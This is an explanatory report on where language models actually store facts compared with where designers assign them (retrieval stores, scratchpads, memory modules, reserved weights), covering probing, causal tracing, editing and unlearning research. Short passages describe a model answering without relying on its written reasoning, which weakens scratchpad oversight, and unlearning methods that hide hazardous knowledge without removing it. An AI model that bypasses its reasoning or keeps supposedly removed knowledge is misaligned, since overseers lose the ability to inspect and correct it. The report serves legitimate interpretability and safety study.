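# Whether trained models keep information where their designers intend

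## Where a language model can hold information

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Chatbots use these probabilities to produce answers one word at a time. To predict words well, a model needs many kinds of information, such as grammar, the capitals of countries, today's date and the carried digit in a sum. Designers often decide in advance where a given kind should be kept. They may put facts in a database that the model searches, have the model write out the steps of a calculation before it answers, or confine knowledge of a sensitive field to a marked part of the network that they can later delete. In this report, the *assigned place* of a piece of information is the store, text or part of the network that designers choose for it. Ordinary training does not make a model keep information in its assigned place.

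The example throughout is Ilse Varga, an invented bridge engineer born in Tárnok, a small town outside Budapest. Only a handful of documents mention her. From her name, a model could guess Hungary, and Budapest if it had to name a city, but no general pattern leads to Tárnok. A model that reliably answers "Tárnok" must therefore have the fact from somewhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point by contrasting spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn, with pets' birthdays, which are arbitrary, rarely stated and impossible to infer from patterns.

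### Prediction and training

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. (Tárnok would probably take several tokens, but treating it as one doesn't affect the explanation here.) Given the words "Ilse Varga was born in", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The text that the model can read at any moment is its *context*, which includes the user's question, the model's earlier output and anything that other software has inserted.

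A language model can hold information in two sets of numbers, its *weights* and its *activations*. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. A model may have fewer than a billion weights or several trillion. The activations are temporary, and the network computes them from the current context using the weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, stress that a prompt changes the context and the activations but no weights, so whatever a model picks up during a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from its weights alone, without being given the information in the prompt.

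The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each position the network gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p

If the network gives "Tárnok" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9; if it gives 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook shows that the probabilities of the other tokens drop out of the formula.

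The program then works backwards through the network and calculates a slope for every weight: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. In the simplest version of the method, gradient descent, each weight w takes a small step against its slope,

w ← w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η sets the size of the step. A weight with a slope of zero stays where it is. Every weight that could have lowered the loss moves, in proportion to how much it would have helped. A single sentence about Varga can therefore shift weights all over the network, and most of those weights also serve sentences that have nothing to do with her.

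### Inside a transformer

The standard design for a language model is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of a dozen to a hundred or so blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, describe the vector at each position as a stream that runs up through the blocks. Each layer reads from this *residual stream* and adds its output to it.

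Attention carries information from one position to another, which lets a transformer use earlier text. An attention layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector at every position up to that point. Better matches get larger coefficients α, and the head adds up the "value" vectors of those positions, weighted by their coefficients (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + ...). If an earlier sentence gives Ilse Varga's birthplace as Tárnok, a head at the final word of "Ilse Varga was born in" can put most of the weight on "Tárnok" and carry information about that word to the current position.

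A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get the activations of its *neurons*, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of this layer as a kind of memory. Each neuron has a key, which detects some pattern in the stream, and a value, which the neuron adds to the stream when that pattern appears. On this interpretation, a group of neurons might respond to Varga's name together with "born in" and add a vector that makes "Tárnok" more likely. This picture is helpful but somewhat simplified, because attention layers also have weights that can hold information, and a fact need not be stored in a single neuron or layer.

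After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because every layer only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token. The same score for "Tárnok" could come from a head that copies the word from the context, from feed-forward layers that supply it unprompted, or partly from each.

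### Six places for one birthplace

By default, a model stores Varga's birthplace in its weights if the training text repeats it often enough. The weights are the right place for a good deal of knowledge. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) separates the general knowledge in a sentence about Napoleon's birth (people have mothers and are born somewhere) from the specifics, such as Ajaccio and the date. The general knowledge applies to many other sentences and needs no lookup, while the specifics take up room and help almost nowhere else. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per weight, which would give a model with a billion weights some 250 megabytes for everything it knows, and adds that coverage of little-known entities is uneven. Facts in the weights also go out of date, as *Search From the Start*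 (2026) notes, and correcting one usually takes further training, which can disturb related facts.

A *retrieval store* is a database or document collection outside the network that software searches while the model runs. Usually, in a method called retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds a passage about Varga and places it in the context, where attention can reach it. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), information in weights is expensive to update, and answers drawn from it are difficult to trace to a source. With a store, an editor can correct the entry and a reader can open the passage. But as Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-LMLM*, a standard model with retrieval still keeps its factual knowledge in the weights. Varga's birthplace may therefore be stored in both places, and deleting the database entry removes only one copy. Some newer models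 are trained with the database from the beginning so that it will hold the only copy. Their designers hope this will allow smaller networks and let them delete a fact by erasing a row.

A *tool result* also reaches the model as text in the context, but the model has to request it. The model generates a call, say a search for Varga's place of birth, and an outside program runs the search and pastes in the reply. Jurafsky and Martin mention search engines for up-to-date information, along with calculators, calendars and databases. A tool that searches the designers' own documents is hard to distinguish from a retrieval store, but a tool can also return things that nobody stored beforehand, like the product of two long numbers or a birth register that an archive corrected last week. A model trained last year cannot have that correction in its weights. The designer wants the answer to follow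 the reply and the call to be logged so that someone can check.

The *scratchpad*, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it holds intermediate results. A model asked whether Varga was born nearer to Budapest or to Vienna might write that she was born in Tárnok, then that Tárnok lies just outside Budapest, and then answer. Each sentence joins the context, so the model can use it when generating later tokens. The scratchpad is meant to improve answers to problems that need several steps, and to allow oversight, since a person or a monitoring program can read the steps and catch a bad one. This oversight works only if the answer depends on what the model wrote. Here it might not, because the model could easily guess "Budapest" from the Hungarian surname.

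A *memory module* is a large trained table inside the network, which the network reads at an address computed from its input. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a module called Engram, which computes the address from the last few tokens, so the same short phrase always leads to the same rows. A gate scales the vectors found there by how well they fit the context, and the module adds them to the residual stream. *TF-Engram* (2026) contrasts this with a retrieval system, which feeds raw text back in as context instead of adding vectors directly to the model's internal representation.

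Engram is designed for efficiency. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer spends several early layers working out what a familiar multi-word name refers to, in effect rebuilding a fixed table every time, and that a lookup would free those layers for harder work. Because the addresses depend only on the input tokens, software can fetch the rows ahead of time from cheaper memory, so the table can grow with little extra computation. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that already uses the design. However, the designers cannot read the table's entries, because the rows are weights set by gradient descent like the rest. Feldman and colleagues count learned memories of this family among those that nobody can directly inspect or edit.

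The last place is a *reserved set of weights* that developers set aside so they can delete it later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each block for a single domain, then set them to zero after training. They are concerned about knowledge with dangerous uses, for instance in chemical or biological weapons. Leaving such text out of the training data would be simpler, but good labels are expensive and harmless documents can contain unwanted passages. A developer could also reserve a set of neurons for the personal details of private individuals and zero it after a privacy ruling. The model should then be unable to name Varga's birthplace but still able to locate Budapest.

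### What the training objective leaves open

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. It doesn't depend on whether the model got the information from a database, a scratchpad or its own neurons. If one network copies "Tárnok" from a retrieved passage and another recalls it, and both give it a probability of 0.9, their losses are identical. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation, that developers train networks on inputs and outputs "without regard for their internal mechanisms".

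Training updates do not depend on where the designers intended the model to keep information. For a softmax output, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p is 0.2 for "Tárnok", the update pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8. The score is a sum over heads and layers, so (leaving aside normalisation and effects that pass through later layers) they all receive the same push. This includes heads that could copy the word from the context and neurons that could store it. How far each one moves depends on its weights and its activity at that moment.

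The same formula offers designers some reassurance, because the push fades as p approaches 1. If copying from a retrieved passage already yields the right word, little pressure remains to memorise it. Zhao and colleagues also note that a model must see a fact many times to remember it reliably, and Varga may be mentioned too few times for that. But the model may still be pushed to memorise her birthplace. Other documents may state it with no retrieved passage beside them. The retrieved passage is also text, so if the loss covers it, the network must predict "Tárnok" inside the passage before reading the word there. Unless the word has already appeared in the context, only the weights can help with that prediction.

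To control reliably where a model holds information, designers have to restrict the training procedure, and two restrictions are common in this field. The first, *loss masking*, leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. A model that sees "Tárnok" as a database's reply can then read and use the word, but training doesn't correct the model for failing to predict it. Developers routinely use loss masking in instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, where they compute the loss on the response alone and treat the instruction only as context.

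*Gradient routing* keeps the prediction task the same but restricts the updates by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the piece of data. If the mask is zero everywhere outside the reserved neurons, a document about Varga can change only those neurons.

Either way, someone has to mark the data first. An annotator may mask "Tárnok" in Varga's encyclopedia entry but miss it in a footnote to a history of the local railway. The footnote then trains the weights in the ordinary way. Gradient routing's designers hope it will tolerate such omissions better, because once a reserved region handles a subject, unlabelled text on that subject may train the same region too.

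## What it means for information to be in a place

Suppose a developer keeps Ilse Varga's birthplace in a retrieval store, and a model connected to the store correctly answers "Tárnok". The developer might say that the fact is in the store. That could mean that anyone can look it up there, that the model took its answer from there, that the model would fail without it, or that no other copy exists. These are different claims and they need different tests. For a fact F and a place P:

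- F is *readable* in P if some decoder, given the contents of P, recovers F more often than a baseline without access to P.
- P is *used* for F if changing what P holds about F changes the model's answer to match.
- P is *necessary* for F if removing P destroys the model's answer.
- P is *exclusive* for F if nobody can recover F once P is gone.

A decoder is any procedure that turns the contents of a place into an answer. It could be a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, or a person reading a database row. Whether a fact is readable depends on the decoder. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. They distinguish between carrying information, holding it in a usable format, and using it.

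A place can also carry information about something without letting any decoder recover it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove this with a number M, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a place that holds only M². If the place holds 9, then M is either 3 or −3. Because the two are equally likely, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is always 0. That error is 1, the same as for the best estimate made without looking at the place.

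The baseline matters because a strong decoder may work out the answer from the model's input. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the vectors that a language model computes from a sentence contain as much information about a grammatical property as the sentence does. A probe that reads "Hungarian" from a network's activity on Varga's name may have learned only what Hungarian names look like. The fair comparison is with a decoder that sees only the name.

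To test whether the model uses the entry, a researcher could change "Tárnok" in the store to "Győr", another Hungarian town, and ask again. If the model now answers "Győr", it used the entry. A change to some other answer would not be enough, because damage to a place can disturb an answer for many other reasons. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in a sentence about a man with children. A researcher erases the model's information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But the erasure may also have scrambled the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, which would have had the same effect. Harding therefore requires an intervention to change the information about one property and leave the rest alone, which is easy with a database row but very hard with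 a vector that serves many purposes at once.

Exclusivity requires more thorough testing than necessity. To test necessity, the tester only has to remove P and ask the usual question. To test exclusivity, the tester also rephrases the question, gives hints, applies probes and retrains the model on related material. Because there is always another method to try, tests can refute exclusivity but never fully establish it.

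Researchers also call knowledge "localised" in part of a network. This can mean that the knowledge can be read from that part, that interfering with the part changes the answer, or that editing its weights can change the fact. A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. An engineer could add a neuron to the final layer that strongly favours "Győr" whenever Varga's name appears. This would change the model's answer even though the original answer, "Tárnok", was never stored there.

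When two sources disagree, the question of which one determines the model's answer is separate from all four properties. If the store contains Győr and the weights favour Tárnok, the answer shows which source had priority on that question, but the other source still holds its version. This complicates the test for use, because changing an entry can create such a conflict. A model that still answers "Tárnok" may have ignored the entry, or may have read it and followed its weights anyway. Testing with made-up people helps, because the weights hold no information about them.

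### Where the properties come apart

Suppose Varga's birthplace is in both the store and the weights, and the model normally reads it from the store. The model uses the store but doesn't need it, because it can get the answer from the weights if the entry is removed. Removing only the copy in the weights doesn't change the answer either. A researcher who tried each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither place mattered, and would discover the mistake only by removing both copies.

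*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Sometimes two sufficient causes act together (overdetermination), and sometimes one acts while a backup stands ready (preemption). Both occur in neural networks, so methods that switch off one component at a time probably miss many causes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar backup in the brains of mice preparing a movement. After researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly returned. After they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either hemisphere could maintain the preparation and restore it in the other.

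A model can also fail because it can't reach information that is still stored. If the search program breaks, the model loses every answer that depends on the database, although every row is still there. The model needs the program to look up Varga's birthplace, but the program's code doesn't contain it. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for external memory systems, separates failures to store a memory from failures to retrieve it. It also separates cases where a summary had already dropped an important detail (such as "deathly" from "deathly allergic to peanuts") and cases where the model had the right memory but reasoned badly.

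Inside a network this distinction is harder to draw. For *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) further trained two models, each with about seven billion weights, to forget ten well-known concepts, a process called unlearning. They then restored parts of the original models to see what brought the knowledge back. A score of 1 meant that the outputs matched the original model's. Restoring the value vectors, which feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream, gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients that set how strongly each neuron contributes, in just the last two or three layers, gave a score of 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning had changed how the models call up their knowledge but left the knowledge itself in place.

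The experiment shows that the value vectors still work, but whether they are the store depends partly on how "store" is defined. If a fact is a link between a pattern that detects Varga and a vector that favours "Tárnok", breaking that link damages the store. A feed-forward layer lacks the clear division that a database has between its index and its rows, so any such division is the researcher's choice.

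Conversely, a model's internal state can contain information that is perfectly recoverable but has no effect on the output. Su and Zhang construct a classifier whose internal state contains two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and whose output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe recovers M exactly, yet changing M never changes the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the unused information is even closer to the output. A model must report a label that is either 0 or 1. It gives answer "0" a score of 0 and answer "1" a score equal to the label minus 2, so −2 or −1. The first score is always higher, so the model always answers "0", even though the correct label can always be worked out from the second score.

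Finally, a model may correctly guess an answer that it has not stored anywhere, such as "Budapest" from Varga's surname. Deleting her entry does not change the answer, so the store is not necessary for it, but the weights contain nothing about her.

### Leakage, bypass and excess content

An assigned place may lack some of the four properties. *Leakage* means that information that belongs in the assigned place can also be recovered elsewhere, so the place is not exclusive. *Bypass* means that the model reaches an answer without reading the assigned place, so the place is not used for that answer.

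Leakage and bypass often occur together but don't have to. A model may have memorised Tárnok and still read the store every time, which is leakage without bypass until someone deletes the entry. The guess of Budapest is bypass without leakage. Someone who must erase Varga's data on request should worry mainly about leakage. Bypass is the greater worry for someone who corrects entries and expects the answers to change accordingly, or who reads a scratchpad to check a model's reasoning.

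*Excess content is* information in an assigned place beyond what its designers meant it to carry. For example, a layer might have one number that is supposed to record only whether a person is Hungarian. If training sets it to 0.91 for people from Tárnok and 0.94 for people from Győr, later layers can use the decimals to distinguish the towns. Papers on concept models, which route their predictions through layers of this kind, also call this leakage and often define it through mutual information. The unwanted information here is inside the assigned place, unlike a memorised birthplace, which is outside it.

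### The argument from deletion

The usual case for saying that a fact was only in the store goes like this:

1. The developers deleted the entry for F.
2. The model now fails on questions about F.
3. Therefore the model does not hold F.

The conclusion follows only if the deletion was complete, the model's failure to produce the information shows that it is absent, and the tester subtracted what the model could guess.

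A deletion may be incomplete. The store might list Varga under "Ilse Varga", "I. Varga" and, in the Hungarian order, "Varga Ilse", and an entry for Tárnok might name her among its natives. If one of these survives, the model may still answer correctly, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the answer came from the weights. Leftover entries can also hide leakage. If the search now returns the closest match, a sister born in Győr, the model may copy "Győr" and fail the question, even though its weights may hold the right answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026) therefore test deleted facts with the search switched off as well as on in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*.

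Models often hold facts that they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The criteria exaggerate the gap somewhat, because encoding required only one success out of two, while knowledge required four out of four. Still, a tester who asked only the reverse questions would have concluded that many stored facts were absent.

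A hint can expose some of these facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model the first token of the correct answer and has it complete the rest. Any first token narrows the possible answers, so the test compares the correct one with wrong ones of the same type that were equally likely beforehand.

A model's failure to produce information is even weaker evidence that the information is gone when the model has been trained not to produce it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read what the weights encode. Each network learned to detect several logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true, and then unlearned one clause until it never detected it. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, left the weights for that clause almost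 unchanged. When Kodama and colleagues then trained these networks on only the other clauses, 46% regained the lost clause within 60 passes through the data. A comparison network that had learned from the original network without any examples of that clause never came to detect it.

Full-sized language models give similar results. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned and tested them on others. When the facts came from pretraining, the models reached more than 88% of the accuracy that the original models had after the same retraining.

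Deleting a database row doesn't train the model, so these results don't apply directly to a retrieval store. But a model trained to look facts up may also have learned to give no answer when the lookup returns nothing. It could then fail to answer even if its weights contain the fact.

A model can sometimes guess a fact from the wording of a question, so a test of whether it stores the fact needs to account for guessing. *E-BERT* (2019) showed how much a name can help. BERT, an early language model, correctly named French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it could have guessed this from "Jean". When the researchers removed questions with overly helpful names from a popular test of factual knowledge, they removed 58% of those about native languages. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) also identified facts that models predicted although the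 training text did not contain them. For some, a person's name suggested the answer, and for others, the answer shared words with the question.

A network that stores no facts can still score well on a test of factual knowledge. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones and trained only the prompt. The model scored about 60% on questions about native languages by always giving the most common answer.

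The best baseline is a twin, a model with the same design and training except that it never saw the facts in question. Unlearning research uses the same standard. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning counts as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. Scoring well below the twin is suspicious too. A model that keeps giving wrong answers where its twin often guesses right may have learned which answers to avoid, and for that it needs information about the right ones. (Refusing to answer at all requires only recognising the topic.)

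In an invented example, a developer puts 200 facts in a store, and the model correctly answers questions about 160 of them. Without the store, it correctly answers questions about 24. An otherwise identical model that never trained on the facts gets 20 right, also without the store.

raw leakage = 24 / 200 = 12%

leakage above guessing = (24 − 20) / 200 = 2%

A model could guess most of these answers anyway, so the raw figure of 12% overstates how many facts are stored in the weights. Subtracting the twin's 10% gives 2%, which is slightly low because some facts that the twin can guess may also be stored. If storage is unrelated to how guessable a fact is, and the model correctly answers every fact it has stored, the stored share s satisfies 0.12 = 0.10 + 0.90s, so s is about 2.2%.

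Four extra correct answers are very little evidence that the model has an advantage over its twin. Suppose the model correctly answered the same 20 questions as its twin, plus four more. If it had no real advantage, all four differences would still favour it one time in 16, the same chance as getting four heads in four coin tosses. The developer would need more facts, or ones that are harder to guess, to tell 2% from zero. For the 176 facts that the model missed without the store, the developer has so far shown only that the model didn't give them when asked in the ordinary way.

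## Methods for locating information inside a network

The developer can look for the 176 facts that the model didn't give by examining the network itself. Some methods read its activations, others change the activations and measure the effect on the answer, and one swaps weights between two models. Most evidence about where facts sit comes from activations, although the weights hold a fact from one conversation to the next. A vector in layer 20 may contain information from any layer below it, so a researcher can find a fact in a vector without knowing which weights store it.

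### Reading activations

To test whether birthplaces are readable in layer 20, a researcher can run the model on sentences about thousands of people, record the layer's vector at the end of each name, and train a probe to predict the person's birthplace from that vector. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on people left out of its training data, including Varga. That data must include a few other people from Tárnok, or the probe could never predict the town. If the probe predicts Tárnok from Varga's vector, and an equally good classifier given only her name can't, the fact is readable in layer 20. The sentence about her never mentioned the town, so the information must have come from weights at or below that layer.

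Repeating the test at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. If accuracy jumps between layers 11 and 12, layer 12 either added the birthplace or rearranged existing information into a form that the probe can read.

A large probe can also do well by memorising. Researchers check for this with a *control task*. They might assign each surname a random country, keep it the same wherever the surname appears, and train an identical probe to predict these labels. The model contains no information about the random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising surnames and memorising the country assigned to each. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on real countries and 88% on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 points, and most of its accuracy may come from memorising. A simpler probe that scores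 85% and 30% is better evidence that the information is in the model. The comparison with a name-only classifier is still necessary, because a probe that has only learned what Hungarian surnames look like would also be highly selective.

Even a good probe shows only that information is readable. This includes probes that read a model's answer before it has written any reasoning. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, attribute the field's shift towards interventions to this limit.

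The *logit lens* is a decoder that needs no training. It takes the network's final matrix U, which normally produces the token scores after the last layer, and applies it early, to the vector h from some layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h at layer ℓ)

where norm is the rescaling that the model always performs before this step. If "Tárnok" already has the top score at layer 20 of 32, the fact is readable there with the model's own decoder. There is no probe to memorise anything, so the method needs no control task. But it finds only information that is already in the format of the output. A layer may hold the birthplace in a form that later layers have yet to convert.

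A decoder of this kind can miss information that the model uses. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used a related method called Patchscopes, which pastes a vector into a different prompt and lets the model put it into words. They applied it to vectors at the names of people and other subjects, taken from layers the model needed to answer a question correctly. Patchscopes recovered the full name for only 12.9% of the subjects in one model and 9.1% in another, even though the models evidently had enough information about the subjects to answer.

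### Patching and causal tracing

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a vector by replacing it. A researcher runs the model on "Ilse Varga was born in" and then on the same sentence with the name of a woman born in Győr. The researcher then repeats the first run, replacing the vector at Varga's name in one layer with the corresponding vector from the second run. If the model's answer changes to "Győr", the model uses that vector to complete the sentence. The swap also replaces everything else the vector held about Varga, so it doesn't show which part of the vector mattered.

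Causal tracing is a version of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for stored facts. It takes three runs. The first is normal. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that enter the network for the subject's name, which usually ruins the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the clean vector at one position and layer. The tracing effect is the recovery in the probability p of the correct answer:

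tracing effect = p(noisy run with one clean vector) − p(noisy run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model must name the city where the Space Needle is. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.462, that vector would have recovered half of the probability lost to the noise. In practice researchers restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method can't locate information more precisely than a group of that size.

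A large effect means that the restored vectors carry enough information to recover the answer while other information about the subject is damaged. It doesn't mean that those vectors are necessary, since other vectors might recover the answer equally well.

When Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts, the decisive feed-forward layers were in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. They checked this by editing. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer. In simplified form the new matrix is

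W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where k is the list of neuron activations that Varga's name produces in that layer, and v* is an output that makes "Győr" likely. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other input x, the output changes in proportion to kᵀx, the overlap between x and k, so the edit hardly touches people whose names produce very different activations. (The full method also uses statistics about other names to limit the damage.) Edits worked best at the last token of the name, and they carried over best to new wordings in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

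### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

A ROME edit, like the added neuron described earlier, can insert "Győr" in a layer that never supplied "Tárnok", because the formula works whether or not the old output Wk was related to the town.

Meng and colleagues compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits. Hase and colleagues made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, could recall. ROME and its successor MEMIT edited GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

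They then used ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the other layers except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

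These scores are so close to the maximum that there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the true answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

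The near-perfect scores make a successful edit very weak evidence that a layer stores a fact. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in the layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in a layer that doesn't. If a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that layer 6 stores Varga's birthplace, a successful edit there should raise that probability only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96), or about 51%. The edit does show that layer 6 can influence the answer, which may be enough for someone who only wants to correct the birthplace, but someone who has to erase it can't assume that "Tárnok" is gone.

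Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and chose layers 3 to 10, where feed-forward layers mattered most compared with attention. It also used a more direct method, editing 1,000 facts in each of eight candidate ranges of layers and comparing the results.

### Ablation and backup routes

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or replaces it with an average or a value from a noisy run, and checks whether the model can still answer. Researchers can use this method to look for attention heads that make a model favour its prompt over its weights. However, a component can matter even if the model still answers without it, because another component can take over, as with the overdetermined facts described earlier. Researchers call this self-repair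 the hydra effect.

The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Choe and colleagues tested whether the early results from GPT models held for other models, using 17 models and 100 facts that each model knew. Causal tracing gave large effects for early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too.

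Choe and colleagues then tried to confirm this by severing. They restored the clean vectors as before but kept the output of one kind of layer at its noisy value, and measured what share of the tracing effect disappeared. The table gives that share, to the nearest percent, for the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Feed-forward severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
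| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen-based models. A second kind of ablation, knockout, produced a different result. Choe and colleagues set the output of attention or feed-forward layers to zero at the last token of the subject's name, five layers at a time. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early attention in Qwen models sharply reduced this count. Choe and colleagues trust this result more because attention can carry information around a severed layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

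That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two ablations removed different amounts and measured different things, and producing words related to a subject isn't the same as answering a question about it. The knockout result also has a simpler explanation. According to earlier work that Hochman and colleagues summarise, early attention layers gather the parts of a name into its last token. Without those layers, the vector at "Varga" might not distinguish Ilse from any other Varga, and the model would fail even if feed-forward layers held every fact about her. The experiments are good evidence that Qwen models need early attention to recall facts, but weaker evidence that early attention stores those facts. The results also don't divide neatly by model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the knockout test, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent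 results.

Hochman and colleagues looked for backup routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested each model on 2,000 facts that it answered correctly, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. To find out how early the model finished processing the name, they first copied the vectors at the name after a given layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the copied vectors were sufficient from layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

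The researchers then searched for the smallest set of layers the model needed to retrieve the fact. They passed Merkel's vectors straight from one chosen layer to another and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. No single layer retrieved the fact, and the resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8 in Qwen, counting the vectors that enter the network as the first step. About a third of LLaMA's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

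When the search could continue deeper into the network, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced a third working path. The search extended each path greedily, one step at a time, so it probably missed many others.

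The evidence that alternative paths exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact depths. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended almost four layers later, though their length barely changed. It is also unclear whether a model ever uses these paths without intervention, and they may be remnants of training. But even an unused path matters to someone who wants to delete a fact, because the fact may still be recoverable through it.

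The paths may also explain why tracing and editing give different results. If several layers must process Varga's name in turn, editing any of them can change the answer, even one that only passes on or converts information from another layer.

Ablation, like any other test, can't show that a network stores information only in the ablated part. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

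### Grafting weights

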